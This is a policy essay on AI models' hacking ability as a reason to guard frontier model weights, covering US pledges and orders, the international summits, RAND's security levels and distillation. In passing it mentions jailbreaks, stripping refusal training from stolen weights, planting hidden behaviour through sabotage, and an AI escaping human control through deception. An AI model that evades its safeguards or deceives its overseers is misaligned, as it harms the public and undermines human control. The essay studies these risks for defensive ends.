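# AI Hacking Ability as a Reason to Protect Frontier Model Weights: What Government Documents Say and Ask, 2023 to 2026

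## Model weights and the case for guarding them

A large AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers process a huge amount of text and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the model's output. Everything the finished model can do, from translating a letter to finding a flaw in a web browser, depends on these weights. The *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) of Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes. A file that size is awkward to copy out of a company unnoticed, though it would fit on one large hard drive.

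A frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to run. A 2024 report by RAND, an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

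Since 2023, the governments of the United States, Britain and their allies have said that frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time, may become powerful hacking tools. They have also said that developers must protect the models' weights from theft. Some official texts present the hacking risk as the reason for protecting the weights, but others contain both claims without connecting them. Connecting them requires an argument, which begins with what a person gains by having the weights instead of using the model as a customer.

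### Holding a model and using one

Customers don't have access to the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers through a website or a programming interface, so the developer sees the traffic and can act on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the usual tools: software that flags suspicious patterns of use, identity checks on certain kinds of account, and bans. Toner rates the leading companies' efforts against misuse a "mixed success", partly because tighter filters also block legitimate customers.

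These controls don't apply to someone who runs the model on their own machines. The developer cannot log that person's requests, cut off their access, or fix a gap in the safeguards on their copy. RAND found that, besides the weights, such a person needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

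Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the effects of that training are stored in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that anyone who has the weights can remove such safeguards and give the unrestricted version to others. Further training is enough to remove them, and the developer has no way to recall a copy.

A stolen copy of a model's weights falls behind as the developer improves its own version. The holder also needs specialised chips to run it, and a great many of them for a hacking campaign that runs hundreds of copies at once.

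### Theft, open release and distillation

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a developer's weights, by an outsider who breaks in or by an employee. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best at the time, and perhaps a second, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two findings are consistent if a leak by someone who already had the file does not count as theft, and the review does mention leakage separately.

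Toner lists thefts of other material from the AI industry. In 2023, an intruder read OpenAI's internal messages. In January 2026, a court convicted Linwei Ding, a Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. That spring, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training data. Four terabytes is within the range she gives for the size of a frontier model, so size alone gives the weights little protection.

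In an open release, the developer chooses to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads the weights can do whatever a thief could do with stolen ones. RAND notes that securing particular copies no longer has any value after publication. The case for guarding weights therefore no longer applies to that model.

In distillation, a developer puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. It also said that when it released a new model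 during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Such a campaign produces a partial copy of the model without taking the weights. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale but lets the copier speed up or skip some stages of building another one. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memorandum that the copies fall short of the originals' full capabilities but that the copiers can deliberately strip out the protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

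Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA describes it as a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, CyberScoop reported. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers keep up. This dispute does not affect the case for weight security, because the defences against distillation and weight theft hardly overlap. Securing the weights does not prevent customers from distilling a model by querying it heavily, and a developer that bans those customers' accounts is still exposed to theft. An official document about distillation therefore does not necessarily address the protection of weights.

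### The argument in four premises

The case for guarding weights because of offensive cyber capability, a model's ability to find software flaws, exploit them and carry out attacks, rests on four claims:

1. The model adds much to an attacker's power.
2. Stolen weights deliver that power without the developer's safeguards.
3. The thief could not soon get the same power another way.
4. Protection works, at a bearable cost.

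If a model added little to an attacker's hacking ability, theft would still hurt the company that paid to train it, but hacking ability would no longer be a reason to guard the weights. Industry leaders say the ability is real, and in August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others signed an open letter warning of growing AI cyberattacks (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). Tests of particular models that year are better evidence than the letter.

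But how much a stolen model would help depends on who the attacker is, which complicates the argument. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. Leading states, the top class, are the most likely to succeed in stealing well-guarded weights, but they already employ skilled hackers. An amateur would gain far more from the model but is far less likely to get it. The argument therefore applies to states only if the model improves on expert teams or lets them work at a much larger scale. Otherwise, the danger is that the state loses control of the weights after the theft or passes them on.

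The claim about safeguards can fail if the safeguards on the developer's own service are weak. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, notes that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. If an attacker can get the same help by paying for the service as by stealing the weights, the case for giving theft special attention fails, and money for protecting weights would do more good if spent on monitoring the service. I think jailbreaks weaken the claim but don't refute it.

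A customer who jailbreaks a service still leaves a record, may lose the account, and has to find a new method when the developer blocks the old one.

How soon a thief could get the same power from a freely available model can partly be measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Both figures describe general ability, and the lag in hacking could be longer or shorter. Free models can still do harm despite the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page records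 that one, GLM 5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

If others will soon have the capability anyway, guarding the weights can only delay them. A delay of some months is valuable mainly if software companies use that time to find and repair flaws in their software with the guarded model.

RAND judges that weights are easier to protect than most of a developer's secrets, because the file is large and few people need to read all of it. Staff can work through interfaces that let them use the model but not copy it. *AI Security Priorities* calls protecting weights against the strongest attackers one of the hardest tasks in AI security, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects some measures, such as securing facilities and hardware supply chains, to take years. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns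 Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, named isolated networks and tighter limits on staff access among the steps needed. Mehta adds that such steps could slow the development of new models.

If protection fails or costs too much, the danger is unchanged but is no longer a reason to guard the weights. The remaining options are to strengthen the likely targets or not to build the model. In a more realistic middle case, a developer can keep out criminals but not a determined state. The argument then supports a duty to keep out criminals but does not address what to do about the state.

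### Other reasons for guarding weights

Governments have reasons for wanting weights kept safe that do not depend on hacking at all.

The oldest reason to guard model weights is commercial. Weights are trade secrets, and a model that could not hack anything would still be worth stealing. This reason also applies to training data, chip designs and research ideas, some of which, Toner notes, fit in a single sentence. It gives companies their own motive to invest in security, but it does not explain why a government should require more security than a company would choose for itself. To justify that requirement, the government would have to identify a harm to other people.

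One possible reason to guard model weights is to keep a national lead in AI. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", which looks high compared with a measured lag of months. If the aim is to keep that lead, the main concern is theft by a rival country, and distillation matters nearly as much as theft. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues for government action against distillation in order to keep American capabilities out of China's military and intelligence systems. Those systems might use the capabilities for hacking, but the argument would hold even if they did not.

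Biological misuse and cyberattacks are often mentioned together. Anthropic, for instance, names both bioweapons and malicious cyber activities when it explains the purpose of its safeguards. The argument for guarding weights is similar in both cases, since a thief could remove the model's refusals and use a dangerous capability. But the evidence for each is separate, because a model could be very good at hacking and poor at biology. A text that refers only to "misuse" leaves unclear which risk it means.

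A saboteur, unlike a thief, wants to alter the weights, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour. The size of the file offers no protection against this, because changing a few numbers does not require moving terabytes of data. RAND limited its study to theft, copying and mimicry of weights, though it acknowledged that protecting a model's integrity also matters.

 

### Two questions for every document

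Because there are many reasons to protect model weights, a document can mention both hacking and weight security without connecting them. The first question about any document is therefore whether it states the link, that is, whether it says that hacking ability is a reason to protect weights. The link is explicit if a sentence gives that reason. It is implied if only the structure of the text connects the two, for example where a definition picks out models partly by their use in cyberattacks and a later clause requires security for those models. Otherwise the link is absent, even if the two claims appear close together.

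The second question is how concrete the demand is. An invented example is "Because advanced AI could help foreign states break into critical networks, developers should take appropriate steps to secure model weights." The word "because" makes the link explicit, but the demand is much weaker by the five tests below.

| Test | What passes | The invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The text identifies what needs protecting | Pass: "model weights" |
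| Attacker | The text identifies whom the protection must withstand | Fail: foreign states appear as users of AI, not as thieves |
| Measure | The text describes something to do or a standard to reach | Fail: "appropriate steps" could be anything |
| Check | The text provides a way to find out whether the developer complied | Fail: none |
| Consequence | The text attaches a result to falling short | Fail: none |

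The attacker test is the easiest to misjudge because official texts often describe an enemy who would use a powerful model. It takes a closer reading to tell whether they also describe who would steal it, what skills the thief would have, and whether the thief would come from inside or outside the company.

The answers to the two questions can differ completely. Without the words before its comma, the invented sentence would lose the link, but its demand would be just as weak. A law that never mentions hacking could still order developers to keep weights on servers that organised criminals cannot breach, have an outside auditor test those servers every year, and fine any company that failed.

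## 2023: company pledges and the Biden executive order

The earliest American document on protecting weights covered here is a list of eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House on 21 July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the official fact sheet in an online collection of AI policy documents, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability made commitments with the same wording on weights in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

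### The pledge on unreleased weights

The third commitment is to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model ...". The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), requires a company to limit access to the weights to staff whose jobs require it, and to store and handle them in an "appropriately secure environment". The company must also run a programme to detect insider threats that is as strong as the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets.

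That standard follows from the commercial reason given in the text, that companies should treat the weights as "core intellectual property for their business". This ties the standard to each company's own habits, so a company that guards its trade secrets carelessly could guard its weights just as carelessly and still keep the promise. The fact sheet adds that companies should release weights only on purpose and after considering "security risks", which it does not specify.

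The companies addressed hacking separately, in the first commitment, which covers testing. They promised to examine how their models could help someone find and exploit software flaws, while bearing in mind that the same skills are useful for defence. The commitments do not link the results of those tests to the protection of the weights.

American officials also wanted models protected to preserve the country's lead in AI. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* recounts that Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US cyberspace ambassador, had warned that adversaries such as China might steal companies' models to get ahead. The pledge mentions neither foreign theft nor the US lead.

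The pledge also applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. The text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those released models, so the pledge did not cover the weights of GPT-4 itself. Because it protected only "unreleased" weights, companies remained free to publish weights, and Meta, which had released its Llama 2 model three days earlier, could sign without changing its practice. No outsider would check whether companies complied, and there was no penalty for breaking the pledge. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

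### How the executive order defined a dangerous model

President Biden signed an order on 30 October 2023 that went beyond the company pledges. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and can be used in many contexts. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

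The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; escaping human control through deception; and enabling powerful cyberattacks against many kinds of target through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation".

This sets a high bar for hacking. A model that drafts convincing scam emails, or explains a flaw someone else found, would not meet it. But the words "such as" mean the three listed items are only examples, and a model could meet the definition through its knowledge of biology even if it were useless to a hacker.

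The definition's last sentence says that a model qualifies even if its developer provides it with technical protections against dangerous use. That is the right way to judge a model if the concern is theft, because a thief can strip the protections out. However, the order does not give this reason, and the rule would make just as much sense as a response to jailbreaks. It would also suit openly released weights, on which the order commissioned a separate study from a Commerce Department agency.

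### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing dual-use foundation models or intended to. A company had to tell the government who owned and possessed the weights, and what "physical and cybersecurity measures" it had taken to protect them. It also had to report how it protected the training process against "sophisticated threats", and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, the company had to include the results of any that related to finding software vulnerabilities and building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them.

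Hacking ability appears twice in the order, in the definition that picks out the models and in the test results. The duty to report on weights applies to models that meet the definition. Section 4.2 never gives hacking as the reason to protect weights, so the link is implied through the definition.

On security, the order required companies only to describe their measures. It set no minimum standard and provided for no audit of the answers. A company could have kept its weights on an unencrypted server that every employee could read, and complied by reporting that. The order also did not specify what kind of thief the measures had to stop. The phrase "sophisticated threats" appears in the clause on the integrity of training, which concerns sabotage, and the clause on weights has no similar phrase. Officials would learn which companies held dangerous models and how well those companies protected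 them, and could use that to decide whether to demand more.

The order's legal authority helps to explain why it required only reporting. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for preparing American industry to supply the national defence. The Commerce Department explained in the Federal Register (2024) that the act lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. These information-gathering powers suit a duty to disclose security measures better than a duty to adopt them. The government could have checked companies' answers by inspecting their premises, but the order did not call for this.

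### The threshold of 10^26 operations

A developer cannot be sure before training whether a model will be good at hacking, so the order used the amount of training computation as a stand-in for that ability. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications.

A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes roughly four more operations. For a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters, the number of tokens D that reaches the threshold is:

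6 × 10^12 × D = 10^26

D = 10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.67 × 10^13

To cross the threshold, the developer of a trillion-parameter model would have to train it on more than 16.7 trillion tokens, or about 12.5 trillion words. A model with 20 billion parameters, which is large enough for the order's definition, would need about 833 trillion tokens, so the threshold was far narrower than the definition. The formula behind these figures assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and a trillion-parameter model that used a tenth of them would need ten times as much text.

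The order also required reports from owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for training. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, and at 40 per cent of the maximum, the same run would take about 29 days.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to its hacking ability, because it does not reflect what the developer trained the model to do. The order addressed this problem for biology by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It set no lower threshold for models specialised in finding software flaws. The interim reporting duty would therefore have covered a huge model with no hacking skill but could have missed a smaller one that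 excelled at it.

One part of the order did equate computation with hacking potential. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computers to train large models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Until Commerce worked out a better test, the order treated a model as having such capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the specified size.

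Biden based these cloud rules on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In his letter to Congress, included in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he cited the continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Hacking was therefore an explicit reason for monitoring who trains models on rented machines, but the rules would not have stopped a thief from copying an American company's weights. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that a January 2025 export rule on weights used the same kind of threshold.

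### The proposed reporting rule

On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September it proposed making the reporting permanent. Under the draft in the Federal Register, a company would email the department every quarter if it had done a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The department would then send questions, including one on the measures protecting the weights, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials could return an incomplete answer for correction within 14 days. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

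The draft also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in running a neural network, would count as two operations. If companies had counted it as one, the developer of the trillion-parameter model above could have trained it on about 33 trillion tokens before having to report.

Few companies would have had anything to report. The department estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It acknowledged that the model threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule was mainly preparation for the next generation of models.

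Most of the rule's stated reasons concern the government as a buyer. The armed forces and their suppliers would come to depend on these models, which hostile actors might disable or manipulate, so officials needed to know which models were secure enough to build into defence products. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office behind the rule, also said the reports would help ensure that the technology could withstand cyberattacks.

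Commerce's last reason for wanting test results on dangerous abilities, including the discovery of software flaws, was to ensure that developers had adequate safeguards to keep foreign adversaries and "non-state actors" from stealing or misusing the models. This comes very close to stating a link between hacking ability and protection against theft, since officials who knew how well a model could hack could better judge whether its developer was doing enough to stop thieves. The passage also lists other dangers, including biological weapons and self-replication. Its term "non-state actors" is broad, covering everyone from a lone amateur to a large criminal group. The passage appears in the explanation that precedes the rule, but the rule itself, like the order, would have made companies answer questions about their security without requiring them to improve it.

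Commerce accepted comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. AGORA's entry for the rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), relies on a copy from November 2024 and lists the rule as not finalised. The executive order behind the rule was revoked in January 2025.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it along with dozens of other Biden-era actions and gives no separate reason for doing so. Three days later, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed officials to review all agency actions taken under the old order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI, or propose doing so.

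This left the proposed rule without the instruction it was meant to carry out. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later administration could still use it to demand the same information. The national emergency over malicious cyber activity also continued, as Trump told Congress in March 2025. The direct effect on weight security was that the government lost a source of information about companies' defences, since the order had never required anyone to strengthen them. Some of the 2023 order's tasks resemble those in an executive order of June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

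### The Bletchley and Seoul summits

The July 2023 pledge outlasted the order because companies from other countries adopted the pledge's wording at the second of two international summits on AI safety.

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories were especially concerned about the risks of frontier AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said developers had a strong responsibility for safety, through testing and other appropriate measures, but the declaration does not mention weights or their theft. Shortly before the summit, the British government published a list of recommended practices for developers that included securing weights.

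Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They included all seven companies from the original White House pledge, as well as Cohere and IBM from the September group. The newcomers were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, xAI from the United States and Zhipu AI from China. All 16 promised, in nearly the same words as in 2023, to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for proprietary and unreleased weights.

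Under the Seoul text, each company was also to publish a framework setting out the level at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and how it would keep the risk below that level. Companies set the levels themselves, with input from governments where appropriate. If a company could not keep the risk below its own limit, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. The measures the text suggests include robust security controls for unreleased weights. Unlike the 2023 pledge, this ties the protection of weights to what a model can do, though the text does not single out hacking as one of the risks.

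## 2024: RAND's security levels for model weights

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised robust controls for unreleased weights, but the text does not define "robust". That same month, RAND published a scale that could supply one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts potential thieves into five classes and describes the security a developer would need against each. RAND's newsletter *Policy Currents* (2024) announced the report on 30 May. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, an interim version published in 2023 described about 40 ways to steal weights.

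RAND is a nonprofit with no authority over AI companies, and private donations funded its report. The report belongs alongside the government documents because it describes potential thieves and the defences against them in detail, which the 2023 pledge and executive order did not. Later proposals for weight security, including a draft standard published in March 2026, also use its security levels.

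### How RAND built the scale

The team interviewed 32 people: six government security specialists, six from the security industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. More than half had worked in frontier AI, so the advice drew heavily on people who knew what a developer could put into practice. The team also read academic papers, official guidance and press accounts of real break-ins.

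RAND compiled 38 attack routes in nine groups from these sources. They range from exploiting software that a company forgot to update to extortion, armed break-ins and military takeover. A route made the list if the team found a real case of its use against a digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that remain secret.

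The experts then helped to score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point raises that limit by 20 percentage points. The imagined target is an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remain. Finding and exploiting a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, scores 1 for amateurs, 2 for lone professionals, 4 for criminal syndicates and 5 for states.

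These scores helped determine which defences belong at which level. A defence against a particular route enters at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on it. The rule treats a chance of up to 20 per cent as low enough to ignore, which is reasonable for one attempt but less so for many. If each of five independent attempts has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

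1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

RAND acknowledges that the risk adds up over repeated attempts. It describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of single numbers. The numbers are rough enough that RAND's own counts of the routes open only to states differ, with about a dozen in the summary, eight in the main text, and nine in the published scores.

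The scores are least certain for states, where the experts disagreed most. Many of the national security specialists said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so such attacks are more common than published cases suggest.

### The five attackers and the five levels

Each class of attacker has all the abilities of the classes below it, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

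| Level | Attacker to stop | Effort behind the attack | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls and logs, encrypted weights, two-step login, software updates within two weeks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys for login, break-in tests by an outside firm |
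| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | A few central copies, no direct reading of weights, regular staff screening, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, about 100 security staff, four independent layers |
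| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network or sealed devices, armed guards, nobody working alone, eight independent layers |

A layer is independent if it should hold even after every other layer has failed. The number of independent layers doubles at each step from SL3 because RAND expects states to have a stock of zero-days, any of which might defeat a layer without warning.

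RAND makes weaker claims for the higher security levels. It says a system at SL3 can "likely" stop syndicates or insiders, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

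The staff numbers and budgets are benchmarks, so a smaller group belongs in a higher class if its operation is comparable to a larger group's. An amateur whose model did the work of ten professionals would count as a class-three attacker, and a developer would need SL3 to keep that amateur out. Better hacking models could therefore increase the number of people able to defeat a given security level.

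### A bribed researcher at each level

RAND gives bribery a score of 4 for criminal syndicates. This means that a syndicate trying to steal model weights from a company with basic security would have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of making progress by bribing a researcher to copy them.

At SL1, the company gives relevant groups of employees access to the weights, logs who opens them, and trusts staff to keep sensitive files on company systems. A researcher with access can still copy the weights, and the log is mainly useful for investigating afterwards.

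At SL2, the weights must stay on servers, and the company either blocks stray copies or searches its network for them. This makes theft harder, but the whole development team may still have access to the weights. RAND did not design this level to stop insiders, whom it calls one of the biggest remaining risks.

SL3 removes the researcher's ability to read the weights directly. No more than 20 people can make full copies, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. For research, one of RAND's suggested arrangements is a server on which staff can run any code they like, but which sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying the whole file would take:

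1 terabyte ÷ 400 kilobytes per hour = 2.5 million hours ≈ 285 years

A thief may not need the whole file, because a compressed copy that stores each weight in four bits can still perform decently, and part of a model might be enough to provide a dangerous capability. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a thief needs to copy only a tenth of the model's actual size, or less. At a tenth, the time falls to about 29 years.

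Another of RAND's examples is much less strict. It gives each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One bribed researcher would need about eight years to take a tenth of the weights, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. RAND also suggests a total limit of 1 per cent of the weights per year, or ten gigabytes for this model. A single researcher's allowance of 12 gigabytes a year would exceed that limit.

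At SL4, the limit on outgoing data is built into the hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry more than the limit, and it covers every connection out of the protected area. The researcher could try to secretly change the code that handles the weights, but colleagues would have at least 24 hours to spot and block the change.

At SL5, the weights are kept either on a network with no outside connection or inside tamperproof devices that cannot output them. On the isolated network, several people must approve anything that leaves, and each disc or drive can hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. The researcher may never work alone. After bribing the researcher, the criminals would still have to corrupt the reviewers.

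### RAND's reasons for protecting weights

RAND gives two motives for protecting weights. One is commercial, and the other is that future models may endanger national security, which gives the wider public an interest in a company's defences. RAND names cybersecurity and biotechnology in a single sentence as examples of fields where AI creates risks, citing the Bletchley Declaration and a United Nations resolution.

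The link between hacking ability and weight protection is therefore implied. RAND lists hacking among the risks of AI and gives serious risks in general as a reason for security. It does not estimate how much a stolen model would help a hacker. It also makes no separate case about biological weapons, although the RAND centre behind the report works on biological threats as well as new technologies. The report briefly mentions national advantage as a factor to weigh when choosing a security level.

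That list also includes whether similar capabilities are already available elsewhere. RAND leaves the choice of level to others, so a developer can use the scale to learn how to stop a criminal syndicate, but not to determine whether a particular model's hacking ability makes that necessary. A government that wanted to base a rule on hacking would have to decide for itself how much ability triggers each level.

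### From a scale to a standard

Nevo, the RAND report's first author, wrote about the top level, SL5, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The essay called for a national effort over two to three years, led by the White House. The National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would carry out quarterly mock attacks on important AI systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that works with AI developers on testing, would study with the defence and energy departments whether an SL5 data centre is feasible.

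If that study went well, the government would build small pilot sites for running finished models and then full-scale facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo argues that companies will not pay for this level of security themselves. They would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and a company that spent heavily on security would fall behind competitors that did not.

In the essay, Nevo discusses AI hacking ability mainly as a help to thieves, warning that AI will make attackers with few resources more dangerous to AI companies. This is a reason to strengthen defences even if the model being protected cannot hack, so it is a different argument from protecting a model because it can.

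The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, set out to turn the top level, SL5, into detailed requirements. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the group, states the goal of enabling American AI companies to put SL5 into effect within three to six months of choosing to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, though being thanked does not imply endorsement.

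The online edition from the SL5 Task Force, updated in June 2026, contains 43 controls in 10 families. It builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, and lists only what SL5 adds or changes, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what more it would have to do. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a study of gaps in existing standards, recommends a similar approach.

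The draft focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Its central design is a network with no outside connections, containing zones called weight enclaves that are isolated further. Only systems that need direct access to the weights run inside an enclave, and they run only code that the company has tested and signed. Each enclave must fit in one building, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft of the weights even if every other defence fails.

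Thiergart and colleagues widened the aim from preventing theft to also preventing sabotage and protecting research software that could help a rival build a similar model. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be extremely valuable to a rival state. They do not give hacking skill as the reason for needing SL5.

RAND extended the scale in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 20 experts, identified 44 attack routes and defined five further levels, which a company would add to its protection for weights. An algorithmic insight may be short enough to leak in a conversation, so limits on outgoing data offer little protection. The main defence is to divide knowledge among staff so that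 few people hold all of it.

The comparison helps explain why weights matter so much in an argument about hacking. Someone who steals the weights of a model that can hack has a usable tool immediately. A stolen training method may be more valuable in the long run because it can improve many later models, but the thief still needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite commercial loss, national competition and dangerous capabilities in general as reasons for protecting insights. They add that some insights could let small teams cheaply strengthen models that anyone can download.

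### Can a model in daily use reach SL5?

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that developing the missing measures might take about five years.

The limits on outgoing data show how difficult SL5 is to meet. SL5 includes everything in SL4, and for SL4 RAND suggests that a protected area send out no more data each year than 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At four characters of plain text per token, the area could send all its users combined about 400 tokens, or 300 words, a second.

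That might work if the protected area is a single server, which RAND allows, but it would not work for a data centre with millions of customers. The 5 per cent figure is only an example, and RAND calls for more research on where to set the limit. The experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

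RAND's answer for commercial models is a new kind of sealed device that would hold the weights and return only the model's outputs. Organisations already keep their most sensitive encryption keys in similar hardware, which can use a key without revealing it. However, RAND knew of no such device for AI and did not settle how the weights would move between the many chips that run a large model. Until someone builds a device that works at scale, the objection still applies to models sold over the internet.

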